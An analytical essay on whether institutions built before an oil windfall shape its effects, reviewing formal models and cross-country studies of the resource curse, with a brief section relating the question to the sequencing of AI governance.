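# Whether institutions built before a windfall predict outcomes, and what that implies for the order of AI governance

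## What it means for institutions to come before a windfall

Norway and Nigeria are the usual pair of examples in arguments about oil and development. When companies found oil off Norway in the 1960s, the country had governed itself since 1905 and had a competent civil service with little corruption. Nigeria's oil industry dates from 1956, when the country was still a British colony. Norway now ranks at or near the top of the United Nations' Human Development Index. Nigeria's real income per person had fallen back to its 1975 level by the 1990s, according to the political scientist Terry Lynn Karl in *The Perils of the Petro-State* (1999). Many people conclude that a country has to build its institutions before the money arrives. Karl argues in *The Political Challenge of Escaping the Resource Curse* (2007) that managing oil wealth is "essentially a problem of historical sequence", and that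 good institutions have to come before anyone exploits the oil.

Two countries are weak evidence for a rule. Bhavnani, Fasolin and Lupu (2026), in *Oil Windfalls and a Conditional Political Resource Curse*, note that Norway is only one case. It also differed from other oil producers in many ways before it had any oil. Mehlum, Moene and Torvik (2011), in *Mineral Rents and Social Development in Norway*, mention that it industrialised early, found its oil late, and needed technical skill to extract it offshore. Any of these differences might explain part of its success. The rule is also imprecise, because "institutions" can mean a country's courts and civil service or a law about one oil fund, and "before" can mean before the discovery or before the revenue, which may be more than a decade apart.

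### Terms

A *rent* is income above what a company needs to keep a resource in production. If a barrel sells for $70 and costs $25 to produce, including a normal profit for the company, the rent is $45. A state can take up to that amount without giving the company a reason to shut the well. A *windfall* is a large rise in income that owes little to the recipient's own effort. In Brazil, a federal formula divides offshore oil royalties among municipalities by location, population and the world oil price. When prices rose sharply after 2003, as Bhavnani and colleagues describe, royalties to the median municipality tripled in real terms, and no local official had a say in the increase. Rents can continue steadily for decades, while a windfall is a change in income. Saudi Arabia earns rents every year, but it received a windfall when the oil price quadrupled in 1973 and 1974.

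The *resource curse* is the hypothesis that resource wealth harms growth, democracy, taxation or peace. Smith and Waldner's *Rethinking the Resource Curse* summarises the supporting research, in which oil states are more likely to be autocratic, have weak bureaucracies, suffer civil conflict and grow slowly. Karl's 2007 chapter gives a typical example, the drop in Saudi income per person from $28,600 in 1981 to $6,800 in 2001. On its own, such a drop mostly reflects a fall in the oil price. An outcome counts as a curse only if it is worse than what the country would have achieved without oil, which nobody can observe directly.

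A *rentier state* gets most of its revenue from rents and so depends little on taxing its citizens. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) put oil's share of state revenue at 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia and about 30 per cent in Norway. They class both as rentier states, but only Saudi Arabia qualifies by this definition. Norway's share is lower partly because its governments, as Karl notes, resisted the temptation to cut ordinary taxes and use oil money instead.

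*State capacity* is a state's ability to carry out its decisions, including collecting taxes, keeping records and enforcing the law. It can vary widely within one state. Karl describes oil states whose sophisticated energy ministries and national oil companies could bargain hard with foreign firms, but which never developed the offices to tax their own populations. *Fiscal capacity* is the part of state capacity used to raise tax revenue, and researchers usually measure it by non-resource taxes as a share of GDP. A government that collects 30 per cent of GDP, 22 points of it from oil, has a fiscal capacity of 8 per cent on this measure. The measure reflects willingness to tax as well as ability. Alaska pays oil money out to its residents and, in Karl's account, has no personal income tax or sales tax, although it could probably collect both.

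*Executive constraints* are the limits that legislatures, courts and other bodies place on a ruler. The Polity dataset, which scores countries' political institutions, rates these constraints from 1, where the ruler faces no regular limits, to 7, where another body such as a legislature has at least as much power as the ruler. Karl mentions a Venezuelan president who used an oil fund to secretly buy weapons and send them to Central America. This would have been much harder if he had needed the legislature's consent for each withdrawal.

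Capacity and constraint do not always go together. A dictatorship may tax efficiently, and a state with a parliament may barely be able to keep records. Norway had both, so we cannot tell from its history which mattered more. Torvik (2018), in *Formal Institutions and Development in Low-Income Countries*, sees the same problem across the whole field. Good institutions tend to occur together, so a study's estimate of one institution's effect may include the effects of others.

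### General institutions and windfall rules

*General institutions*, such as courts, the civil service, tax offices and checks on rulers, exist whether or not a country strikes oil. *Windfall rules* are laws and bodies that a government creates for a particular windfall, such as a spending limit, a licensing regime or a sovereign wealth fund (a state-owned investment fund, often financed by resource revenue).

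Norway had its general institutions before the oil windfall but worked out its rules for managing the windfall afterwards. Production began in the early 1970s, and parliament passed the law creating the oil fund only in 1990. Lie's *Learning by Failing* traces the fund to earlier policy failures, not to a master plan made when oil was first found. Norway is therefore a poor example for people who cite it as a reason to set up a fund early.

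Windfall rules also seem to depend on general institutions. Norway and Alaska have laws that keep their oil funds out of politicians' day-to-day control. Karl argues that this requires open budgets, a fairly independent central bank, the absence of urgent needs, and courts that can deal with theft, and that no member of the oil exporters' organisation OPEC had these in any meaningful way. A ruler without such checks has little reason to restrict himself. Evidence on how states organise their oil industries is similar. Norway gives policy, commercial operations and regulation to three separate bodies, and development agencies have considered recommending this design to other countries. *Exporting the 'Norwegian Model'*, a study of ten oil-producing countries, found that the design worked where the state already had high institutional capacity and robust political competition. Some countries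 with unchallenged leaders did adequately with a single body performing all three functions.

These categories can overlap. Indonesia had a balanced-budget law before the oil boom of 1973, and Karl credits it with restraining the kind of spending that grew out of control in other OPEC countries. The law applied to budgets in general, but it functioned as a windfall rule. The International Monetary Fund also contributed to this restraint, having intervened in Indonesia just before the boom and limited its borrowing.

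### Before what?

Oil production starts some years after a company announces a discovery, and large revenue may take longer still, because contracts often let companies recover their costs before the state receives its full share. Cust and Mihalyi (2017), in *The Presource Curse*, give the example of Kazakhstan's Kashagan field, which took 13 years to begin producing. In Tanzania and Mozambique, large offshore gas finds from around 2010 had still produced nothing when they wrote.

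In an invented country, Corvania, a company finds oil in 2000 and starts pumping in 2008. From 2014, oil supplies more than a tenth of the state's income, which counts as large in this example. Parliament passes a law in 2010 that requires the government to save half of all oil revenue.

| Milestone | Year | The savings law of 2010 is |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | 2000 | ten years late |
| First production | 2008 | two years late |
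| First large revenue | 2014 | four years early |

Corvania legislated before its windfall if a researcher dates the windfall from revenue, but after it if the researcher dates it from discovery or production. The threshold for "large" revenue also matters, because if it were a twentieth of state income, the law might have come after all three dates.

Borrowing complicates this further. If Corvania's government began selling bonds in 2003 on the strength of the find, it was spending oil money eleven years before much of it came in, and a law about oil revenue would not have covered those bonds. Cust and Mihalyi think the period between discovery and production deserves more attention than it usually gets in the design of savings funds.

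The choice of date also affects how general institutions are classified. Suppose Corvania scores 6 for executive constraints in 2000, but army officers seize power in 2005 and the score falls to 2. The country had strong constraints before its windfall if the windfall began with the discovery, and weak ones if it began with production. If the officers seized power because they wanted the oil, the low score in 2008 is itself an effect of the discovery. That is a good reason to score institutions at discovery or earlier, though the score may then describe a government that no longer exists when the money comes.

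### Three claims

"Institutions first" can stand for any of these:

- The *conditioning claim*: a windfall's effect depends on the institutions in place when it arrives.
- The *delay claim*: good institutions are harder to build once the windfall has begun.
- The *early-rules claim*: windfall rules passed before the money arrives hold better than rules passed afterwards.

The classic statement of the conditioning claim is *Institutions and the Resource Curse*, in which Mehlum, Moene and Torvik argue that natural resources put a country's institutions "to a test". More resources lower national income where people gain more by grabbing rents than by producing, and raise it where institutions favour producers. To check this, a researcher must compare windfalls of similar size in places with different institutions and show that the effects differ. An average over all oil countries is little help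 because the effects may run in opposite directions. Torvik writes that oil probably made Nigeria poorer and Norway richer, and he doubts that their average is the interesting thing to measure.

Brazil's royalty formula comes closer to a fair test, because the towns did nothing to bring about the money they receive. Across roughly 950 municipalities, Bhavnani and colleagues found that oil money raised the re-election rates of incumbents, particularly where institutions were weak. But the institutions themselves were not randomly assigned. Towns with strong ones may also be richer or better educated, so the comparison alone cannot show that repairing a weak town's institutions would change the money's effects there.

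If the conditioning claim is true, governments have a reason to strengthen general institutions, and perhaps to leave oil in the ground until they have done so. But the claim alone does not mean they must finish before the oil comes, because a country that could build courts and tax offices just as easily afterward would waste some money and some years, and could then catch up.

The delay claim rules out that option. Karl argues that when oil arrives while a state is still forming, power becomes over-centralised and oil money takes the place of domestic taxes. Rulers can then borrow against future oil and postpone reform for longer than other governments could. Torvik adds that a discovery or a rise in the value of resources may give people in power an incentive to erode institutions. Testing the delay claim requires measuring institutions over many years before and after the windfall and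 comparing them with those of similar countries that had no windfall. Growth figures do not settle it, and neither does support for the conditioning claim. Mehlum and colleagues point out that institutions may determine how resources affect growth even if resources leave institutions unchanged. In *Cursed by Resources or Institutions?* (2006), they use the phrase "double resource curse" only for countries where bad institutions turn resources into a burden and the resources then make the institutions worse.

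The delay claim could mean that a windfall may damage institutions that already work, or that it may stop new ones from forming. Norway's civil service survived the oil, which is some evidence against the first reading for strong states. But Norway's experience doesn't show whether a country that starts without a working tax office can build one while oil revenue funds the government.

The delay claim gives policymakers the deadline they were missing, so it favours building general institutions quickly or slowing extraction. Karl holds a strong version of the claim but does not consider latecomers beyond help. She writes that countries cannot choose their historical sequence, so they need substitutes for the institutions they lack. She would start by making companies and governments publish what they pay and receive.

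The early-rules claim is about particular laws, and its reasoning is that a spending limit is easier to pass while the money is hypothetical and nobody yet depends on it. To test the claim, researchers would need a set of such laws, all dated against the same milestone, and a record of whether governments obeyed, amended or worked around them. Whether a rule held can be hard to judge, because a government can obey it on paper while going deeper into debt. Cust and Mihalyi report that Ghana saved the required $484 million of oil revenue but also borrowed $4.5 billion on international markets. Cautious governments may also be the ones that legislate early, in which case their caution, rather than the date of the law, could explain the saving.

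A government that accepts the early-rules claim should pass specific laws soon, even though it has to guess at the size and timing of the money. One that rejects it can wait and write rules later with better information. Norway fits the conditioning claim well but the early-rules claim poorly, because it prospered even though its fund law came almost two decades after production began. A country could equally pass an exemplary oil law before producing any oil and then ignore it, if its courts were weak and its president unchecked.

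### The same question about AI

Governments now face decisions of this sort about AI, and people on several sides cite oil precedents. Drago and Laine expect income from advanced AI to give states the incentives of rentier states, and they stress that Norway built its democracy and bureaucracy before it found oil. Haraldsen (2026), in *Kan Oljefondet bygge Norges KI-fremtid?*, asks whether Norway's oil strategy would work for AI. In the United States, OpenAI's chief executive has raised the idea of AI companies giving stakes to a public fund like Alaska's, according to a Financial Times report carried by Digi.no (2026). Rules for compute, meaning the chips and data centres that train and run AI systems, and bodies to oversee those systems are also under discussion. Teige (2026), in *Norway and Britain's AI Pact*, reports that the two countries signed a statement of intent in November 2026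 to explore joint AI testing and secure hosting for public-sector computing. Companies already sell AI systems, but the largest gains have yet to arrive, so governments are in a position like that of an oil state that has begun production but has yet to receive most of the revenue.

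## Models of why the order might matter

Formal models can show which assumptions are enough to produce a resource curse, but not whether those assumptions hold in Nigeria or anywhere else. Four models are relevant to whether the order of events matters. They differ in who makes the decisions and, most importantly, in whether institutions can change after the money arrives.

### Producers and grabbers

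Mehlum and colleagues model a country with a fixed number of entrepreneurs, N, who each choose to be a producer or a grabber. Producers run modern firms and earn a profit, while grabbers make nothing and spend all their time getting hold of the resource rent, R, for instance through corruption.

Institutions enter as a number, λ, between 0 and 1. It gives the amount of rent a producer receives for every dollar a grabber receives. At λ = 0 the grabbers take everything. At λ = 1 everyone gets an equal share, so nobody gains by giving up production. With P producers and G grabbers, the payoffs are:

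- Grabber: R / (G + λP)
- Producer: profit from production + λ × the grabber's payoff

Entrepreneurs switch between producing and grabbing until none can gain by switching. Everyone produces if λ is at least R / (R + total profits when all N produce). Below that threshold, some entrepreneurs grab, and the two occupations pay the same. The threshold rises with R, so institutions that keep everyone producing after a small windfall may not do so after a large one.

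Production is more profitable when more people produce. Modern firms generate income that people spend on other firms' goods, so each entrepreneur who leaves production reduces the profits of those who remain.

An invented economy that meets the paper's conditions illustrates the effect. It has 200 workers, 40 kinds of goods and 20 entrepreneurs. A worker using traditional methods makes one unit. A modern firm needs one worker to operate, and each additional worker makes two units. If P entrepreneurs produce, each earns a profit of 120 / (80 − P). If all 20 produce, each earns 2, and national income is 200 in wages plus 40 in profits. The country then receives a windfall of 24.

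| Institutions | Producers | Grabbers | Payoff per entrepreneur | National income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any λ, no windfall | 20 | 0 | 2.0 | 240 |
| λ = 0.5 | 20 | 0 | 3.2 | 264 |
| λ = 0.25 | 13.3 | 6.7 | 2.4 | 248 |
| λ = 0.15 | 9.4 | 10.6 | 2.0 | 240 |
| λ = 0 | 5 | 15 | 1.6 | 232 |

At λ = 0.5, the country gains the full 24. At λ = 0, fifteen entrepreneurs become grabbers and get 24/15 = 1.6 each, the same as each of the five remaining producers. Total profits from production fall from 40 to 8, so the country loses 32 and gains 24 from the windfall. Without the spillover between firms, profit would stay at 2 per firm, twelve entrepreneurs would become grabbers, and the 24 they stopped producing would cancel the windfall.

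Mehlum and colleagues prove that additional resources lower income in any economy that has grabbers, but the middle rows show that the windfall as a whole can still raise income. At λ = 0.25, income rises to about 253 as the windfall grows to 13, then falls to 248 as it reaches 24. The country then has grabbers but is still richer than it would be with no windfall. In this example, the windfall as a whole lowers income only if λ is below 0.15.

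This is a model of the conditioning claim, and the paper's growth regressions are consistent with it. It does not support the delay claim, because the model takes λ as given. If a reformer raised λ from 0 to 0.5 ten years after the windfall, the grabbers would return to production and income would reach 264, the same as if the reform had come first.

Timing can also matter because, in the model's long-run version, the number of entrepreneurs grows towards a steady level, and a country with few of them is more vulnerable. With 16 entrepreneurs instead of 20, the example's threshold for λ rises from 0.375 to 0.44. A country with λ = 0.4 would therefore have grabbers if the windfall came early but none if it came late, even with the same institutions. This is an argument for having an industrial economy before the windfall. Norway had such an economy as well.

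### Politicians who pay for votes with jobs

The entrepreneurs in that model compete for rents without any government deciding who gets them. *Political Foundations of the Resource Curse* (Robinson, Torvik and Verdier, 2005) starts from the fact that the state owns the oil in most oil countries. The main actor is a politician who faces an election between two periods. Before the vote, he decides how much of the resource to extract and how many voters to put on the public payroll. He keeps whatever rent is left over, and if he wins, he also gets the rent from the second period. Public jobs pay better than private ones but produce less (nothing, in the simplest version).

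The incumbent uses jobs because voters would not believe a promise of cash, since he would rather keep the money once he has won. A job he hands out before the election is hard to reverse, and he cares somewhat about members of his own party or ethnic group, so he will keep them on. His rival would fire them, so the new employees have a reason to want the incumbent to win.

The politician hires until one more job costs him as much as it brings in. He pays the wage now, and again later if he wins. Each job raises his chance of winning, and winning is worth the future rents minus the wage bill. Suppose the wage is 1, his chance of winning is 60 per cent and winning is worth 100. Another job costs him 1.6 on average, so he gains from it only if it adds more than 1.6 percentage points to his chances. If a boom doubles the value of winning to 200, the threshold falls to 0.8 points, so he hires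 more people, who leave more productive work.

Institutions determine how many votes a politician can win by handing out jobs. Where the civil service hires strictly on merit, jobs win no votes, so no boom makes patronage worthwhile and national income rises with the resource price. Where jobs win many votes, a boom may lower income, although it need not, because the country still receives the extra rent. A politician who might lose office also extracts too fast, because he cares too little about what he leaves in the ground. A lasting boom leads him to buy more security in office, which brings extraction closer to the efficient rate and partly offsets the harm from patronage.

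The results also depend on when the boom comes. A lasting boom increases patronage, and so does one that people expect only after the election. A boom confined to the period before the election reduces patronage, because the politician sells more of the resource at once and leaves less for the election winner. So a government that expects oil money in ten years may start giving supporters public jobs now, if it can pay them from other revenue or loans. Institutions built only when the first oil revenue arrives would be too late to prevent this.

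The link between jobs and votes is weaker than it looks in the original paper. In a later note, *Political foundations of the resource curse*, Robinson, Torvik and Verdier (2013) admit an error in the politician's payoff. The payoff included the cost of being fired for everyone in a defeated politician's group, even people who had never held a public job. Once this is corrected, the original explanation of why job offers are credible no longer holds. The note instead assumes that public jobs win votes, and the main results follow from that assumption. These results also apply to dictators, who need supporters too, if jobs win loyalty in the same way.

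Like Mehlum's model, this one supports the conditioning claim. Merit hiring would remove the curse, but the model doesn't include the decision to adopt it. An incumbent who adopted merit hiring would give up his best means of staying in power just as power became more valuable.

### Rulers who no longer need taxpayers

Wiens (2013) objects in *Natural Resources and Institutional Development* that both models take institutions as given and analyze a windfall's effects within them. This makes it look as though a country could escape the resource curse by changing its institutions. Wiens instead examines when a ruler would agree to the change.

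The players in the game are a ruler, an elite and the ordinary citizens. They compete over a benefit worth 1, such as a pot of public money, which the ruler controls at the start.

1. The ruler keeps the benefit (Wiens calls this preying), gives the elite private goods such as monopolies, or gives the citizens public goods such as schools and the rule of law.
2. The elite and the citizens each respond by staying loyal, by lobbying for a change at some cost, or by exiting. Exit can mean emigrating, moving assets abroad, backing a rival or joining a revolt.
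3. If a group lobbies, the ruler gives in or ignores it. A group that he ignores can then stay or exit.

Two quantities decide the outcome. L is the value to the ruler of a group's loyalty, and X is what the group would get by exiting. Loyalty is valuable if L is greater than 1, because it is then worth more to the ruler than the benefit he gives up to secure it. An exit threat is credible if X is greater than 0, which is what a neglected group gets by staying loyal. In equilibrium:

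- The ruler preys if and only if each group lacks either a credible exit (X ≤ 0) or valuable loyalty (L ≤ 1).
- He serves the citizens if and only if they have both, and the elite either has no credible exit or is worth less to him than the citizens are.
- He serves the elite if and only if the same holds with the two groups reversed.

Bargaining power alone therefore does not guarantee that citizens benefit. If the elite can also leave and matters more to the ruler, he buys the elite's support and the citizens get nothing.

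The game so far includes neither oil nor a constitution, so Wiens adds both in prose. Suppose a ruler with no limits on his power needs the citizens' taxes. He promises to spend the money on the citizens, but they know that nothing stops him from breaking his word. To make the promise believable, he has to hand over some control, for example by letting a parliament oversee the budget. On this account, a ruler accepts constraints because he needs support and has no easier way to get it.

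Resource revenue lowers the value of citizens' support to a ruler. Suppose the citizens' loyalty is worth 1.5 to him, mostly because of their taxes, and the elite's is worth 1.2. Both groups can credibly threaten to leave, so he serves the citizens. When oil money replaces the taxes, the value of the citizens' loyalty falls to 0.6, and he serves the elite instead. If the money also lets him do without the elite, he becomes predatory. He has no reason to offer anyone a parliament in either case.

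If elections already decide who rules before the oil comes, the ruler still needs citizens' loyalty afterward because he needs their votes, and they can still threaten to vote for somebody else. Wiens concludes that the same revenue that blocks new constraints can leave existing ones in place.

The delay claim then holds under these conditions:

- The country lacks firmly entrenched limits on the ruler's discretion when the state comes to rely on resource revenue.
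- The revenue replaces support that he would otherwise have had to bargain for.
- The reliance continues.

Under these conditions Wiens considers new constraints highly unlikely, though not impossible. The deadline for building them is the point at which the state comes to depend on the money, rather than the discovery or the first barrel. Corvania, the invented country that discovers oil in 2000 and earns large revenue from 2014, would have about fourteen years to build constraints, or fewer if its government could live on loans secured against the oil.

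Wiens assumes that "firmly entrenched" constraints keep citizens powerful, which comes close to assuming that the constraints survive. The game explains why a ruler with oil would not create a parliament, but not why he could not close an existing one. He could spend oil money on soldiers and judges as well as schools. Oil may also do less to free a ruler who fears invasion or a popular revolt, because he may need his citizens for reasons other than tax.

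Wiens does not test the theory systematically but discusses Venezuela, which other researchers had listed among countries that became democratic during or after a resource boom. Venezuela held elections from 1958 to 1999, but the president controlled most spending through state agencies whose budgets the congress did not oversee. Wiens therefore does not count it as a country that acquired real constraints after its oil windfall. The distinction is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because a critic has to find a country that acquired effective constraints after a windfall, not just elections.

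If the argument is right, asking an unconstrained oil government to adopt transparency rules, as Karl recommends, will achieve little, because the rules threaten the people who would have to pass them. Wiens suggests starting instead with the ruler's dependence on ordinary taxes.

### Tax capacity as an investment

Wiens assumes that oil removes the need for taxes. In Besley and Persson's model (2010; *Pillars of Prosperity*), the government chooses how much fiscal capacity, or ability to tax, to build. Fiscal capacity is a stock of tax inspectors, records and systems for checking what people earn, and it determines the highest tax rate the state can enforce. The government pays for new capacity today but can use it only in the next period, and part of the stock wears out in between.

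In Besley and Persson's model, two groups, each half the population, compete for power. The group in office sets taxes and divides the revenue between public goods, which benefit everyone, and transfers. For each dollar it transfers to its own members, it must give the other group a fixed fraction of a dollar. Besley and Persson call institutions cohesive when this fraction is close to one, and they interpret cohesiveness as the result of checks on the executive or good representation of the opposition. The group in office may lose power to the other before the next period.

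This gives three kinds of state. In a *common-interest state*, the government spends its revenue mainly on public goods, and whoever is in office invests in tax capacity. In a *redistributive state*, the group in power takes much of the revenue for itself and invests in tax capacity because it expects to stay in power. A *weak state* has poor institutions and frequent changes of power, so nobody invests in tax capacity that the other side will probably use.

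A common-interest state that expects resource income has less reason to build a tax system. It spends its last dollar on public goods such as schools, and each further dollar spent on them is worth less than the one before, so tax revenue is worth less if oil is already going to pay for them. A redistributive state's reason to invest in taxation does not change, because its last dollar goes to the ruling group as cash, and another dollar of cash is worth the same to the group's members whether or not the state has oil.

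Suppose, for example, that when a government spends g per person on public goods, the next dollar is worth 2.25 − g/60 to each citizen. Raising that dollar costs citizens a dollar in tax, and building the capacity to collect it costs another T/40, where T is the tax revenue per person that the state can already collect. A government keeps investing in capacity until the next dollar is worth 1 + T/40, which is its total cost.

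| State | Tax revenue, no oil | Tax revenue, 20 of oil income expected |
|---|---|---|
| Cohesive | 30 | 22 |
| Not cohesive, ruling group 75 per cent sure of staying | 20 | 20 |

Without oil, the cohesive state invests until tax revenue is 30, where the next dollar of public goods is worth 1.75. With oil, it stops at 22. In the other state, the ruling group gives nothing to its opponents. The group is half the population, so a dollar of revenue per person gives each member two dollars, or 1.5 on average after allowing for the chance of losing office. The group spends 15 on public goods, takes the rest, and invests until tax revenue is 20, with or without oil.

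Besley and Persson predict that taxation falls most in the state with the better institutions. This reverses the usual rentier-state prediction, in which unconstrained rulers use resource money to stop taxing people and avoid answering to them. Masi, Savoia and Sen (2024), in *Is there a fiscal resource curse?*, expect constraints on the executive to protect taxation, and their data from 62 developing countries go against Besley and Persson's prediction. Norway, which kept its ordinary taxes, doesn't fit that prediction well either.

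The prediction depends on the unconstrained government already putting any extra dollar into transfers before the oil comes. If it starts doing so only because of the oil, its tax revenue can collapse. If the ruling group in the example had faced a 60 per cent chance of losing power, it would have built enough capacity to raise 15 for public goods without oil, but no capacity with oil.

In this model, a common-interest state that collects less tax because it has oil may still be serving its citizens well. But if the oil price falls, the state may no longer have a working tax office, and rebuilding one takes time and money. The expectation of future oil money discourages investment in tax capacity, and that expectation can begin with the discovery. Revenue the state already has can have the opposite effect, because it makes the investment easier to afford.

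### Which claims the models support

| Model | Conditioning claim | Delay claim | Early-rules claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mehlum and colleagues | Yes | No, institutions are fixed | No |
| Robinson and colleagues | Yes, if patronage wins enough votes | No, institutions are fixed | No |
| Wiens | Yes | Yes, for limits on rulers | No |
| Besley and Persson | Yes, for taxation, but cohesive states may see the largest fall | Partly, for tax offices only | No |

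None of these models includes a savings law, so none shows that a government will obey one because an earlier government passed it before the money arrived. In Wiens's model, citizens have no reason to believe an unconstrained ruler's promises, and a savings law would be another such promise. The politician in Robinson's model would want to break the law before an election, and more so if he expected prices to stay high. Besley and Persson include a rule about sharing money, but they assume that every government obeys it. A model of the early-rules claim would need to include a reason why a law becomes harder to break as it ages. For example, voters might come to expect the savings, or a fund's managers might gain the power to defend it.

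## Countries compared by the institutions they had before oil

Testing the conditioning claim across countries requires a measure of institutions from before the windfall, and such measures are hard to find. Commercial ratings of corruption and the rule of law begin only around 1980, when many oil states had been exporting for decades. The Polity scores go back to 1800, but they cover a country only from independence, and some countries had oil before then. Several studies cited as evidence about prior institutions therefore rely on scores from during or after the windfall.

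### Growth and a rating from 1982

Mehlum and colleagues tested their model of producers and grabbers on 87 countries. They estimated how average growth in income per person from 1965 to 1990 varied with a country's primary exports (farm products, fuels and minerals) as a share of national income in 1970, and with an index of institutional quality from 0 to 1. They also included the product of these two numbers, an *interaction term*, which lets the effect of resources differ between countries with good and bad institutions. They found:

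Effect of resources on annual growth = −14.34 + 15.40 × institutional quality

Extra primary exports worth 10 per cent of national income lower growth by 1.4 percentage points a year where institutions score 0, and by 0.7 points where they score 0.5. Where institutions score 1, the same exports raise growth by 0.1 points. The effect reaches zero at a score of about 0.93 (14.34 / 15.40). Only 15 of the 87 countries had institutions that good, so on this estimate resources slowed growth in most of them, though less where institutions were better. The exact threshold deserves little weight because both numbers in the ratio are uncertain. If the 15.40 were 17, the threshold would be 0.84.

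The index averages five ratings, for the rule of law, the quality of the bureaucracy, corruption, the risk of expropriation and the risk that the government will repudiate contracts. All five date from 1982, seventeen years after the growth period starts and nine years after the oil price began to quadruple. A country that grew quickly from 1965 could afford better courts by 1982, and a country whose officials had grown corrupt on oil money would already have a low score.

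The regression supports the claim that resources and growth went together better in countries that had good institutions late in the period. People often take a stronger claim from it. One defence of that reading is that institutions change slowly, so a country's rank in 1982 was probably close to its rank in 1965. But this assumes that oil has little effect on institutions, which contradicts the delay claim.

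### Taxes in 62 developing countries

Masi and colleagues study taxes instead of growth. They compare each country with itself over successive five-year periods from 1995 to 2015, which removes the influence of anything fixed, such as geography. They measure fiscal capacity by income taxes as a share of all non-resource taxes, since income taxes take more administration than most others. At the start of each period, they record the country's executive constraints on the Polity scale, renumbered to run from 0 to 6.

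They find harm only from oil, gas, coal and minerals, which are extracted at a few sites. When these resources' share of national wealth rises by one percentage point, the income-tax share falls by 0.61 points in countries with a constraints score of 0 and by 0.46 points at a score of 1. At scores of 2 or more, the estimates are not distinguishable from zero. Farmland and forests show no such pattern.

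Using data on 91 countries from 1981 to 2011, Masi and colleagues concluded in a 2018 working paper that a fiscal resource curse depends on the institutions countries adopted "before they became resource-rich". The 2024 article repeats the phrase. But neither dataset measures institutions that early. Both take the constraints score from the start of each short period, so Nigeria's earliest possible score comes more than twenty years after its oil industry began. The studies show what happens when a country that may have had resources for decades gets more of them under the constraints it has at the time. If anything, this is encouraging for late reformers, because a country that raised its score from 0 to 3 in 2000, long after its first oil, would count as well constrained in the next period.

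The two versions also differ on which resources are harmful. In the working paper, minerals and forests reduced the income-tax share under weak constraints, and oil had no significant effect at any score. In the article, oil is harmful and minerals are not. Between versions, the researchers changed their measure of resources from yearly rents to the share of natural resources in national wealth. Constraints mattered under both measures, which makes that finding more credible, but the result for oil looks fragile.

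Masi and colleagues illustrate their finding with Indonesia and Nigeria, which both had authoritarian governments during the oil boom of 1973 and 1974. Indonesia's President Suharto faced few legal limits but left economic policy to a team of technocrats and let investors move their money abroad. His regime scores 1 on the renumbered Polity scale, and Nigeria's military governments score 0. Indonesia's non-resource taxes rose from about 5 per cent of GDP in 1990 to 10 per cent in 2015, while Nigeria's rose from about 3 per cent in the early 1990s to 4 per cent in 2010.

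The researchers then estimate how much non-resource tax each country would have collected if oil prices had not started rising in 2002. Nigeria lost revenue worth about 2.5 per cent of GDP, and Indonesia had no measurable loss. Both countries had elected governments by 2002, so this comparison is not between Suharto's technocrats and Nigeria's generals. Something else, perhaps including the tax offices each country had built by then, must explain part of the difference.

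### Using geology to isolate the effect of oil

Comparing countries that produce a lot of oil with countries that produce little can mislead, because oil companies prefer to drill where governments are stable and respect property. A badly governed country may have plenty of oil that stays in the ground. In the data it then looks like a country without oil, which makes oil seem less harmful than it is.

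Economists deal with this problem by looking for an *instrumental variable*, something that affects the outcome only by changing oil production. Cassidy (2019), in *The Long-Run Effects of Oil Wealth on Development*, uses sedimentary basins, areas where the earth's crust sank and filled with sediment over millions of years. Oil forms in these basins, and governments can't create them.

Suppose two groups of countries are alike except that one has more basins. The group with more basins produces 2 log points more oil and scores 0.08 lower on a democracy scale from 0 to 1. Adding one log point multiplies production by about 2.7. If basins affect democracy only through oil, the extra oil must have caused the whole difference, so each log point of oil lowers democracy by 0.08 divided by 2, or 0.04. Cassidy uses a refined version of this calculation, first predicting each country's oil production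 from its basins and then relating democracy, taxes and income to the predicted production. He holds constant the country's region, land area, coastline, mountains, tropical land and good soil.

Geologists distinguish 24 types of basin, and nobody has ranked them by how much oil they hold. Cassidy tried different groupings and chose the one that best predicted production. It consists of basins formed where two continents collide, like those beside the Zagros mountains in Iran.

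The weak point of any instrument is the assumption that it has no other route to the outcome. Cassidy ran several checks:

- Before 1940, when hardly any country earned much from oil, countries with more of these basins were no less democratic than others. From 1940 onwards they were.
- Oil may have influenced where some borders run. Leaving out the 61 countries where this is plausible, out of 157, barely changes the results.
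- The basins are common in countries that had large Muslim populations in 1950. When Cassidy holds this constant, the estimated harm to democracy shrinks and is no longer statistically significant, meaning that it could easily be due to chance. The effect on taxes remains large and significant.

Taking all countries together, Cassidy finds that oil production between 1966 and 2008 lowered democracy, raised corruption, reduced non-resource taxes as a share of GDP and raised income per person. In his main estimates, it did not significantly increase civil conflict, coup attempts or political purges.

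He gives the effect on democracy in the wrong units. He writes that a one per cent increase in oil production lowers the democracy score by 0.038, which would be enormous. But he then multiplies 0.038 by 4.24 log points, the typical spread between countries (one standard deviation), to get a fall of 0.16. So 0.038 must be the effect of one log point, and a one per cent increase lowers the score by about 0.0004. His percentages for taxes and income are correct, because he measures those in logs too.

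On these estimates, an increase of 4.24 log points (about seventyfold) lowers democracy by roughly the difference between the United States and Colombia, halves the tax share and raises income per person by about 36 per cent.

### Strong and weak constraints before 1966

Cassidy then divides countries by their average executive constraints from 1950 to 1965, counting those that averaged 3 or less on the scale from 1 to 7 as weakly constrained. Of the studies that sort countries by political institutions, this one comes closest to measuring those institutions before the windfall, because the scores precede both the oil production he studies and the price rises of the 1970s. But ten countries were already earning at least $100 a head from oil in 1950, so oil may have shaped their scores.

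The table shows the effect of the same seventyfold increase in each group, worked out from Cassidy's coefficients.

| Outcome | Weak constraints, 1950–1965 | Stronger constraints, 1950–1965 |
|---|---|---|
| Democracy score in 2008 (0 to 1) | −0.19 | −0.11, not significant |
| Non-resource taxes as a share of GDP, 2000–2008 | −37% | −5%, not significant |
| GDP per person in 2008 | about +90% | smaller gain, not significant |

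A country that would have collected 20 per cent of GDP in taxes without the extra oil collects about 13 per cent with it if its constraints are weak, and 19 per cent if they are stronger.

These figures do not establish the conditioning claim, because an effect can be significant in one group and not in the other even if the true effects are equal. Cassidy tested directly whether the effects were equal and could not reject equality for any of the political outcomes, including taxes. This is unsurprising for democracy, where the estimate for the stronger group is about 60 per cent of the estimate for the weaker one. The gap for taxes is much wider, but the samples are small and the estimates imprecise. Only 116 countries have a score for 1950 to 1965, and his preferred type of basin predicts oil too poorly within each group, so he had to use other types.

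The comparison also leaves out countries that became independent after 1965, because they have no score for the earlier years. Angola, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates are missing for this reason. All three produced oil before they governed themselves, which makes them the most relevant cases for studying the order of events.

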